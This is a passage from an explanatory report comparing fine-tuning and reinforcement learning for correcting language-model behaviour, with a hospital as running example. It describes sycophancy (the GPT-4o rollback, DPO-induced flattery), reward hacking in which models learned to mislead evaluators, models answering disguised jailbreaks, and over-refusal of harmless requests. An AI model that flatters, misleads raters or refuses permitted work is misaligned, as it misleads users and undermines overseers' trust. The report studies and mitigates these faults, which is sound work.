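| Using software tools | 30.9 / 4.1 / 22.7 | 43.3 / 9.3 / 52.6 |

The same solutions helped Qwen in science and planning but harmed Gemma in both. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the teacher, a Qwen model whose strategies are closer to the Qwen student's than to Gemma's. Woodward and colleagues' physics results are consistent with this explanation, since their best teacher was the one whose style was closest to the student's. However, a comparison of two students is weak evidence, and only Gemma had already had instruction training.

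RLVR also lowered Qwen's score on software tools by 8 points and Gemma's on planning by 4. Qwen's score for following precise instructions fell from 66.2 to 59.6, although Huan and colleagues had seen a slight rise with the same base model.

The team compared the strategies Qwen used in 16 answers to each of 240 questions, before and after RLVR. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 per cent of the later answers used a strategy absent from the 16 earlier ones, but a sample of 16 would usually miss a strategy that the model uses once in a hundred attempts. These figures fit the idea that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often the model uses strategies it already has.

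### What remains of the claim

SFT on bare answers to a fixed prompt produces something close to memorisation, a result that Lin and colleagues reproduced and then explained. Reinforcement learning works better with narrow training data because the model writes out its own solutions and can keep several that work. In these experiments, SFT matched RLVR when the examples contained varied prompts or worked reasoning and suited the student model, so the broader claim that SFT as a method cannot generalise no longer holds.

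Good examples can be hard to get. Lin and colleagues and Hou and colleagues both relied on answers from models they had already trained with reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues skipped that step but needed a larger reasoning model as the teacher.

All the reinforcement learning in these comparisons was RLVR, on tasks with answers that a program could check. None of the studies tested RLHF or DPO. Hou and colleagues' result suggests that training on the model's own answers would also help in RLHF. But a reward model that scores a confident tone higher would strengthen whichever strategies produce that tone, on new cases as well as old.

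The studies also give little reason to hope that general reasoning training will correct medical errors, so a hospital needs training cases from medicine. Scores on HEAD-QA, the healthcare exam, hardly changed in any of the studies. RLVR on mathematics changed the Qwen models' scores by 2.6 points in Huan et al., 0.9 in Cheng et al. and 0 in Hou et al.

### One template or fifty varied cases

Suppose the hospital wants to correct the metformin error and writes fifty training prompts from one template, changing only the patient's name and age. Every patient has severe kidney failure, and every answer advises against metformin. Kidney function never varies, just as the commands in Sokoban never did, so the model can ignore it. The model may learn to advise against metformin for everyone, and it would still get full marks on a test built from the same template.

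Reinforcement learning on these prompts would not reliably prevent this. Suppose that before training the model checks kidney function 10 per cent of the time, avoids metformin as a blanket rule 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise ignores the kidneys. The check and the blanket rule both receive full reward on every training case. Under Cheng and colleagues' formula, the trained model uses the check 67 per cent of the time and the blanket rule 33 per cent, so it would refuse a suitable drug to one in three patients with healthy kidneys.

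If half the training patients have healthy kidneys and should get metformin, a rule of never recommending it fails on half the cases. Only checking kidney function works on all of them, so the model learns to check. SFT on examples that write out the check would also teach this, while SFT on answers alone would leave the model to guess the rule.

Fifty cases could combine five drugs with kidney-function limits, five ways of presenting the patient and two levels of kidney function. The presentations might include a one-line question, a long discharge letter and a table of results in different units. Each example would state the patient's kidney function, compare it with the drug's limit and draw the conclusion. If the model doesn't know the limits, the prompt can supply them so that training doesn't also have to teach new facts. The hospital could also sample eight solutions to each case from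 its own model and have a pharmacist keep the sound ones, which would give up to 400 examples.

No study here has tested this on clinical cases, so the hospital would have to. The test should use a sixth drug and a sixth kind of presentation, neither seen in training, and should again include patients with healthy kidneys. With fifty test cases and an accuracy of 90 per cent, the standard error is about 4 points. That is precise enough to detect a model that has learned a blanket rule, which would get about half the cases wrong, but not to show whether SFT or reinforcement learning is better if they differ by a few points.

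## Flattery, unsafe advice and verbal habits

Suppose a model assures a patient that his chest pain is indigestion, but lists the same symptoms as signs of a heart attack when a doctor asks. The model can already produce the right answer, and needs training to give it to everyone. Behavioural errors like this often come from post-training itself, when the reward favours something other than a good reply.

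*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists some early cases of such reward hacking. One model learned to write barely readable summaries that scored well on an automatic measure of quality. Another, whose reward model was based on votes from a question-and-answer website, learned to write longer and worse replies.

A slight bias in the ratings can have a large effect. Suppose raters comparing two replies to the patient choose the one that agrees with him 62 per cent of the time, perhaps because it sounds kinder. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreement then adds 0.5 points of reward. If 10 per cent of the model's replies agreed with such patients before training, the exact solution to the RL objective with a $\beta$ of 0.1 multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^5$, or about 148, so 94 per cent of replies would agree after training. If the raters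 had preferred the honest reply 62 per cent of the time, fewer than 0.1 per cent of replies would agree.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and withdrew it days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

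OpenAI trains such updates with SFT on ideal replies, followed by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, including whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

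A change of weights can be enough to reverse which reply wins. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal has a fifth of the total weight, the honest reply wins by 0.4 points. If it has two-fifths, the flattering reply wins by 0.2. (OpenAI did not give its real weights.)

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was less specific. It said that the team had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Both accounts are OpenAI's own reading of events, and OpenAI describes the later one as an early assessment. Neither describes an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs signal is a likely but unproven cause.

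OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users' response. That response was weak evidence because it came partly from the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that were now part of the reward, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on it.

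By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behavioural faults, even when user tests look good. OpenAI's immediate fix was to restore the old weights, so the episode does not show which kind of training would have corrected the new ones.

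### Whether preference data favour agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that several earlier studies found some kinds of sycophancy grow stronger after RLHF. The suspected cause in those studies was that human preferences favour replies that support the user's view. A reward model fitted to such preferences can learn to reward agreement in general, and reinforcement learning then amplifies this bias, as in the example of the patient with chest pain.

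However, preference training can also make a model sycophantic even when the preferred answers agree with users no more often than the rejected ones. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published versions from each stage of training. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time after SFT and 32 per cent after DPO. The final stage, RLVR, left the rate about the same.

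In about half of the DPO pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. No human rated the answers. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo on these pairs alone, it gave in 35 per cent of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent.

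The pairs themselves look harmless. Only 4 per cent contain more than one exchange with the user, and Blank and colleagues found no case in which the model wrongly backs down. A judge model labelled 5.9 per cent of preferred answers and 6.4 per cent of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's stance. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was the preferred one 10.6 per cent of the time.

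Blank and colleagues conclude that a faint signal is spread across the whole dataset. DPO makes a model more likely to write whatever the first model would write more often than the second, and a tendency to give in is part of that difference even if no single pair shows it. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not reduce the sycophancy, whereas training on 75,000 pairs picked at random from this half of the data was enough to produce it. SFT on the preferred answers alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, which fits this explanation because SFT does not use the contrast with the small model.

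To test this more widely, they trained 15 versions of OLMo on answers from different pairs of models. The more sycophantic the preferred model was relative to the rejected one, the more sycophantic OLMo became (R² = 0.76). Larger models also tended to be more sycophantic, though, so other differences between large and small models may explain part of the correlation. The tests covered only multiple-choice questions and student models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

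A developer can reduce the risk by drawing preferred answers from many models. The other half of OLMo's pairs came from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and training on those pairs alone produced less than half of the full increase in sycophancy. Tülu 3's developers also used a mixed pool, and the model became slightly less sycophantic after DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's pairs with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled instead.

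### Approval and correctness

If raters cannot tell a good answer from a persuasive one, RLHF might also teach a model to persuade them. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about long passages and programming problems. Their 45 evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program.

After training, evaluators approved 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points more of the answers and 14.3 points more of the programs, but correctness barely changed. The evaluators also became worse at spotting mistakes. With one of the two reward models for the passage questions, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. (The programming reward did not come from human ratings. A program earned it by passing the two easiest tests for the problem, as a stand-in for a hurried human check, so this part of the experiment was closer to RLVR with a weak test.)

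Later work has undermined these figures. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. After fixing the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a LessWrong post of the same title, they say they do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. That incentive is still a good reason to have pharmacists check doses with enough time and a reference book, but the 2024 numbers are not a reliable measure of how much RLHF trains models to mislead people.

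### Training against flattery

SFT can remove a good deal of sycophancy with few resources. The usual method, from 2023, attaches a made-up user opinion to each question and trains the model to give the correct answer whatever the opinion. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, compared this method with GRPO on SmolLM3-3B, using the same 800 true-or-false questions for both. They counted how often the user's opinion changed the model's answers to 100 new questions.

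| Training | Answers changed: before | Answers changed: after | Compute (SFT = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on synthetic examples | 24% | 1% | 1 |
| GRPO, reward for correct answers (RLVR) | 23% | 5% | About 60 |
| GRPO, reward without known answers | 23% | 4% | About 85 |

The three results are too close to rank, since each method had a single run and one question is worth a percentage point. GRPO clearly needed more compute, because it generated 64 replies to each question while SFT used examples that already existed. This experiment gives no reason to spend that extra compute on reinforcement learning when a task has known answers.

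The last method is for cases where nobody has the correct answers. Each of the 64 replies contains an answer and a guess at the percentage of people who would say "true". An answer gets a higher reward if it is more common among the replies than the guesses predicted, so simply joining the majority is not enough. This uses neither human ratings nor a check against the truth. The method can only bring out what the model has already learned, and would preserve anything it had learned wrongly. Of the five models Mytsyk and colleagues trained this way, only SmolLM3 and Phi-3 became significantly less sycophantic on these questions.

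SFT can also work without anyone writing correct answers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a set of questions. They then added a sentence to each question in which the user favours a wrong option, and trained the model to give its original answer anyway. They compared this with SFT on answers from an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and with DPO. In each DPO pair, the preferred answer was the model's response to the original question, and the rejected answer was its response when the user's opinion was included.

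| Training | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 67.8% | 86.0% |
| SFT on an older model's answers | 61.8% | 73.0% | 81.4% |
| DPO | 72.0% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| SFT on the model's own answers | 61.7% | 79.5% | 89.2% |

The figures show how often the model avoided the wrong option that the user suggested. SFT on its own answers helped each of the three models and did not lower either Gemma model's accuracy on ordinary questions. SFT on the older model's answers made Gemini 2.5 Flash more sycophantic and lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 90.3 to 66.4 per cent.

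DPO was the best method for the smallest model and the worst for Gemini, which had been the most resistant to flattery before training. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Its most resistant model, Qwen3-8B, gave in more often after DPO on all four datasets, whereas SFT on the preferred answers made it give in slightly less often on three of them. A model that is already resistant has little room to improve, but that doesn't explain why it would get worse. One possible cause is likelihood displacement, which Razin and colleagues found when the two answers in a pair were too alike, but neither team tested for it.

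### Learning when to change an answer

A model can also become too resistant to correction. If a doctor objects to a correct answer without giving a reason, the model should keep it. If the doctor supplies a test result that proves the answer wrong, the model should change it. Ma and colleagues tested both behaviours. After the model answered a question, they either suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure, or gave it a note with evidence for the right one. They then trained four models with pairs that rewarded resistance to pressure, pairs that rewarded accepting evidence, or both.

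The results for Llama-3.1-8B, trained with DPO to check factual claims, show the problem. The figures are changes in percentage points.

| DPO pairs | Gives in to pressure | Accepts evidence in a reference note | Accepts the same evidence from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure only | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Evidence only | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

When trained only on pairs about pressure, the model learned to resist objections but also stopped accepting good evidence. Training on both kinds of pair preserved most of the resistance, and the model accepted evidence at least as often as before.

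DPO on pressure pairs reduced giving in for 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In 9 of those 12, the model also became less willing to accept evidence in at least one of the two forms. SFT on the preferred answers reduced giving in for 13 combinations, 9 of them with the same trade-off, so the problem does not come from DPO alone. The trade-offs counted include some minor losses, such as one case where the model accepted the user's evidence 1.2 points less often but the reference note 5.0 points more often. Training on both kinds of pair helped, but DPO still produced a mixed result in 7 of the 16 combinations.

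Shared neurons may be part of the explanation. Ma and colleagues found that the sets of neurons with the most influence on each behaviour overlapped far more than expected by chance, so training that weakens one behaviour can easily weaken the other. A hospital that trains its model to stand firm should therefore include cases in which the doctor is right, and test the model on those cases separately.

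### Unsafe advice and needless refusal

Refusal involves a similar trade-off. A model should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, but it should tell a nurse who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. A model that refuses both requests would still get a perfect score on a safety test that contains only harmful requests.

Irpan and colleagues measured both errors after training models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play. They kept only requests that the model refused in plain form but answered in disguise. SFT then trained the model to give its plain refusal to the disguised version, while DPO used pairs that ranked the refusal above the harmful answer. In another arm, the refusals came from an older model in the same family. Each cell below gives the share of harmful requests the model answered, followed by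 the share of harmless requests it refused, averaged over two tests of each kind.

| Training | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% / 6% | 66% / 5% | 58% / 6% |
| SFT on an older model's refusals | 11% / 17% | 12% / 23% | 13% / 15% |
| DPO | 22% / 11% | 10% / 19% | 6% / 26% |
| SFT on the model's own refusals | 27% / 11% | 15% / 9% | 6% / 25% |

Every method made the models much safer but also made them refuse more harmless requests. No method had the lowest rate of both errors on any of the three models. On Gemma 3 27B, DPO would prevent about 5 more harmful answers per 100 harmful requests than SFT on the model's own refusals, but would add about 10 needless refusals per 100 harmless ones. The refusal rates are imprecise because there were only 191 harmless requests, and they are much higher than a hospital would see in ordinary use because those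 requests were chosen to look dangerous.

DPO had the opposite effect in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, probably because most of their pairs contained two refusals, whereas each of these pairs contained a refusal and a harmful answer.

The training data contained no harmless requests, so the models unsurprisingly learned to refuse too much. Developers usually add prompts that look dangerous but deserve an answer, such as the nurse's question. Irpan and colleagues left these out to compare the methods on their own, and they expect that a suitable mixture would reduce the needless refusals. They also tried training the model's internal activations, instead of its answers, to stay the same when a disguise is added. On Gemini 2.5 Flash this gave fewer needless refusals (12 per cent), but the model still answered 38 per cent of harmful requests.

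The study had no reinforcement learning arm, so it cannot show whether RLHF or RLVR would produce a better balance. The result would depend heavily on the reward. If the reward is 1 for refusing a harmful request and there is no penalty for refusing a harmless one, a model can maximise its reward by refusing everything, much as a reward for abstention can teach a model to answer nothing.

### How the goblins spread

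In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175 per cent more often than before and "gremlin" 52 per cent more often. The words appeared in metaphors and at first seemed harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward used in reinforcement learning, from which it spread into the SFT data.

The first clue came with GPT-5.4, when the creatures became even more common. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, called Nerdy, instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

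OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a separate reward that scored style, not correctness. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare replies to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score replies containing either word higher. Nobody had intended to reward these words, but using them was evidently a reliable way to sound playful.

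The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without that prompt. Ren and Sutherland saw a similar spread from one training question to another.

Reusing the model's replies then made the habit harder to remove. Developers often use replies from reinforcement learning as SFT examples, so a verbal tic in one model can become a training target for the next. OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a filter that deleted every example mentioning a creature would have removed good examples too.

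OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex not to mention them. This hides the habit without changing the weights, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creatures back.

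The trace is convincing, but it is not a controlled experiment. OpenAI did not report training otherwise identical models with and without the Nerdy reward, or give figures from a model trained after the repair. The same method would work for other verbal habits. If a law firm's model ends every contract summary with the same disclaimer, the developer can compare the rewards that replies to the same prompt receive with and without the disclaimer, then search the SFT examples for the phrase. Training the model on summaries without the disclaimer may achieve little if a later stage still rewards it.

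### When narrow training changes other behaviour

Faults more serious than a verbal tic can also spread. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, a pattern researchers named emergent misalignment in 2025. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mention insecure code as one such kind of training data in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. Their team at OpenAI had earlier found that training on bad health information has a similar effect. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on careless medical answers could therefore make it less honest about other subjects too.

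Jagadeesh and colleagues asked whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as truthfulness, admitting uncertainty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare. In one kind of scenario, the model has to acknowledge uncertainty instead of overstating a scientific conclusion. They mixed a small number of these conversations into an otherwise ordinary run of reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained another model from the same starting point, with the same reinforcement learning compute but without the new conversations.

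The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered subjects such as deception, reward hacking, harmful advice and mental health. Its score on a sycophancy test was among those that improved. The count does not include the size of the improvements. It is also weaker evidence than 44 independent results, because scores on tests of related faults are likely to be correlated.

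The experiments with restricted data say more about whether improvements spread to other subjects. A model trained only on health conversations still improved on tests of reward hacking and deception outside health. When Jagadeesh and colleagues removed all the health and science conversations, the model still improved on health questions, which they graded against criteria written by physicians. The training seems to have strengthened general tendencies rather than only improving answers about medicine.

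Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the training. Prompts to play a harmful character had less effect on the trained model than on the comparison model, while prompts for helpful health advice worked equally well on both. They also fine-tuned the trained model on inaccurate medical advice. Its health answers held up somewhat better than those of another model, and its behaviour outside health held up much better. They acknowledge that this protection might come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the traits, because the other model had received no reinforcement learning.

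Their announcement doesn't specify whether people, a reward model or another language model scored the replies, so the result can't be clearly classed as RLHF or RLVR. Adding these conversations to reinforcement learning improved behaviour well beyond the subjects they covered, but without an SFT arm, the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning was necessary. Testing that would require training another copy of the starting model by SFT on good replies to the same conversations, then running the same 53 evaluations.

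## Lost capabilities after a correction

Correcting a hospital model's drug advice may make the model worse at arithmetic, replying in Spanish or refusing dangerous requests. Tests of the corrected task do not reveal such losses, so the hospital could release the model without noticing them. Many studies have found heavy losses after SFT, but researchers disagree about whether the cause is SFT itself or the settings developers use.

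### The alignment tax

When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with RLHF, the model scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests, notably two of reading comprehension, one of common-sense reasoning and one of French-to-English translation. They called this an "alignment tax", because the training that made the model more useful to customers also made it worse at other tasks.

They reduced the tax by mixing pre-training updates into reinforcement learning. In outline, the objective becomes

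$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\log \pi_\theta(z)]$$

Here $z$ is a passage from the pre-training text $D$, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the added term, which keeps such text probable while the reward changes the model's replies. Adding this term greatly reduced the losses in capability, and the labelers liked the replies as much as before.

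Researchers call mixing earlier data into later training "replay". *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) tested it on very small models that learned English first and then Spanish. A high learning rate during the Spanish training made the models forget more English. Replay prevented this extra forgetting, so the models could be trained at a high learning rate and learn Spanish much faster. A hospital that starts from another company's model rarely has the original pre-training text, but it could mix in similar public text.

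The alignment tax appeared under RLHF, so reinforcement learning can cause forgetting. The two main studies that now favour it for retaining capabilities both used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### Evidence that reinforcement learning forgets less

*RL's Razor* compares SFT with reinforcement learning on mathematics, chemistry questions, software tool use and picking up a can with a robot arm. For reinforcement learning, the team trained the language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, with GRPO and the robot's model with a similar algorithm. Both received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For SFT on mathematics and chemistry, other models wrote the answers, and the team kept only those with the right result. The team measured forgetting with six tests of common sense, factual accuracy, general knowledge, instruction-following and programming.

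The team trained dozens of models, drawing on 80 possible combinations of settings for SFT and 10 for GRPO. They plotted each model's score on the new task against its score on the old tests, then drew a curve through the best trade-offs. As the new score rose, the old scores barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. They fell most steeply in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss. In chemistry and tool use, SFT preserved some of the old abilities at moderate accuracy on the new task but lost them quickly as accuracy rose further.

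Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the target gain and the non-target drop for the two larger models. A negative drop means the non-target scores rose.

| Model and target task | SFT: gain / drop | GRPO (RLVR): gain / drop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
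| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

SFT on arithmetic puzzles also damaged the Llama model's ordinary conversation. Its replies beat GPT-4's in 41.6 per cent of comparisons before training, 42.0 per cent after GRPO on the puzzles, and 0.0 per cent after SFT on them. The drop to zero suggests that the model had started to respond to every request as if it were a puzzle.

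Chen and colleagues then tested which part of GRPO protects old abilities. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instructions. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that uses the raw reward instead of an advantage, gave smaller gains but usually about as little forgetting. The remaining candidate was the source of the training answers. SFT on correct answers from the starting model still caused heavy losses, so the answers also have to be updated as the model changes.

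The training answers don't have to be regenerated at every step, however. In tests on two Qwen models and two tasks, Chen and colleagues generated new answers only at the start of each pass through the data. This version of SFT was at least as accurate as ordinary SFT and caused little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. Both methods suit a hospital that can check answers automatically, because they need less machinery than full reinforcement learning, although GRPO still caused the least forgetting.

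### Gentler settings for SFT

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that much of this forgetting comes from the training settings. They repeated experiments by Chen and colleagues and by the team that introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method.

One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. With a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ and batches of 64 examples, SFT raised the tool score from 41.2 to 67.4 per cent, but the average on six other tests fell from 65.0 to 54.3. With a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵ and batches of 16, the tool score was 1.03 points lower, a difference of one question out of 97, and the average on the other tests was 9.27 points higher. A developer who compared only the tool scores would have chosen the first setting.

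A lower learning rate makes each update smaller, and a smaller batch allows more updates in the same number of passes through the data. With 12,000 examples and two passes, batches of 128 give about 190 updates and batches of 16 give 1,500. Joshi and colleagues think the extra updates explain why small batches still learn the task at low learning rates.

They also compared gentler SFT with GRPO in four of Chen and colleagues' experiments.

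| Model and target task | SFT, original settings: gain / drop | SFT, gentler settings: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, general knowledge | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

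Gentler settings removed most of the loss every time. On the larger model, SFT matched GRPO in general knowledge. In instruction-following, it retained as much as GRPO but learned less. On the smaller model, GRPO always retained more and also learned more general knowledge. The "original settings" are those in Chen and colleagues' published training script. Their paper lists a learning rate ten times lower for the 8-billion-parameter model, but Joshi and colleagues reproduced the heavy losses with the rate in the script.

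For their main comparison, Joshi and colleagues tried 21 settings for SFT and 42 for SDFT on each of three tasks: chemistry, tool use and US bar exam questions. They averaged the drop in performance over nine other abilities, including mathematics and safety.

| Task and method | Setting chosen for gain and retention: gain / drop | Setting chosen for gain alone: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, SFT | 34.6 / 1.4 | 36.8 / 8.5 |
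| Chemistry, SDFT | 37.0 / 3.2 | 38.3 / 6.4 |
| Tool use, SFT | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.8 |
| Tool use, SDFT | 28.5 / 2.1 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Bar exam, SFT | 23.3 / 9.9 | 23.3 / 9.9 |
| Bar exam, SDFT | 26.7 / 5.4 | 26.8 / 8.5 |

SFT and SDFT did about equally well on chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, SFT lost 9.9 points on other tasks and SDFT lost 5.4, even though SDFT also learned more. If a law firm will accept a loss of at most 3 points, the best gain on the bar exam was 7.3 points with SFT and 18.5 with SDFT. Many of the test questions were rewordings of training questions, so some of these gains come from recalling the training answers. Even so, SFT did worse than SDFT on the task closest to a law firm's own work, despite careful tuning.

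### Whether a lower learning rate is enough

Joshi and colleagues credit a similar finding to an earlier paper by Jiacheng Lin and others, *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, which showed that lower learning rates can reduce the loss of general abilities while giving comparable results on the new task. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) takes such findings as a sign that limited storage in the model is not the only cause of forgetting, since the learning rate changes how much a model forgets without changing its size.

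Chen and colleagues also tried a lower learning rate for SFT on the model's own answers. It reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same accuracy on the target task, even after ten passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues saw a milder version of this. A third pass at a low learning rate helped slightly, but the result was still worse than after two passes at a higher rate.

A lower learning rate can even make a model lose more of its other capabilities. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on long mathematical reasoning at two learning rates. After one pass through the data, its instruction-following score had fallen from 64.2 per cent to 54.3 per cent at 5×10⁻⁵ and to 40.5 per cent at 1×10⁻⁵. Its programming score rose at the higher rate and fell at the lower one. In their longer runs, scores outside mathematics fell early and recovered later, so training at the lower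 rate may have ended before the model could recover.

### What remains of the dispute

Poor tuning cannot easily explain why SFT did worse than GRPO in *RL's Razor*. The paper tested a range of SFT settings, including a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵ with batches of 16, the same gentle combination that worked for Joshi and colleagues on tool use. However, its main experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model, while Joshi and colleagues used one with 7 billion parameters.

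The two papers conflict more directly on chemistry. *RL's Razor* also reports SFT runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and concludes that high accuracy on the chemistry questions always came with a substantial loss on other tasks. Joshi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the same collection of questions and reached 68.6 per cent accuracy with a loss of 1.4 points. The choice of tests does not explain the conflict, because their model lost only about 0.8 points on average on the six kinds of test that both papers used. The cause may be a difference in the training answers or in what each team considered high accuracy.

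Joshi and colleagues' comparison with GRPO is weakened by uneven tuning: they adjusted the settings for SFT but ran GRPO with only one setting per experiment. They themselves argue that a method can look much worse than it is when it has not been tuned for retention. Their results therefore show that SFT can match a particular GRPO run, but not necessarily the best that GRPO can do.

Reinforcement learning can also cause a model to lose abilities within the task it is being trained on. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual test problems in mathematics and programming during GRPO, and found that models did worse on some problems than they had earlier in training and did not recover. Replay reduced this loss.

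The titles of the papers on both sides claim more than the evidence supports. Developers could have avoided much of the reported capability loss from SFT by choosing other settings, but SFT is easier to get wrong. With SDFT, which like GRPO trains on the model's own answers, a wider range of learning rates separated a mild loss of 2 points from a severe loss of 12 than with SFT. This wider range is valuable to a hospital that can afford only a few training runs. Nobody has yet shown whether GRPO has the same advantage by tuning it and SFT equally on the same large model.

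### Distance from the starting model

*RL's Razor* also offers an explanation of why some training runs forget more than others. It proposes a law: the further a model has moved from its starting point on prompts from the new task, the more it forgets elsewhere. The measure of distance is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained one, and $x$ is a prompt from the new task. A developer can calculate this without any data from the old tasks.

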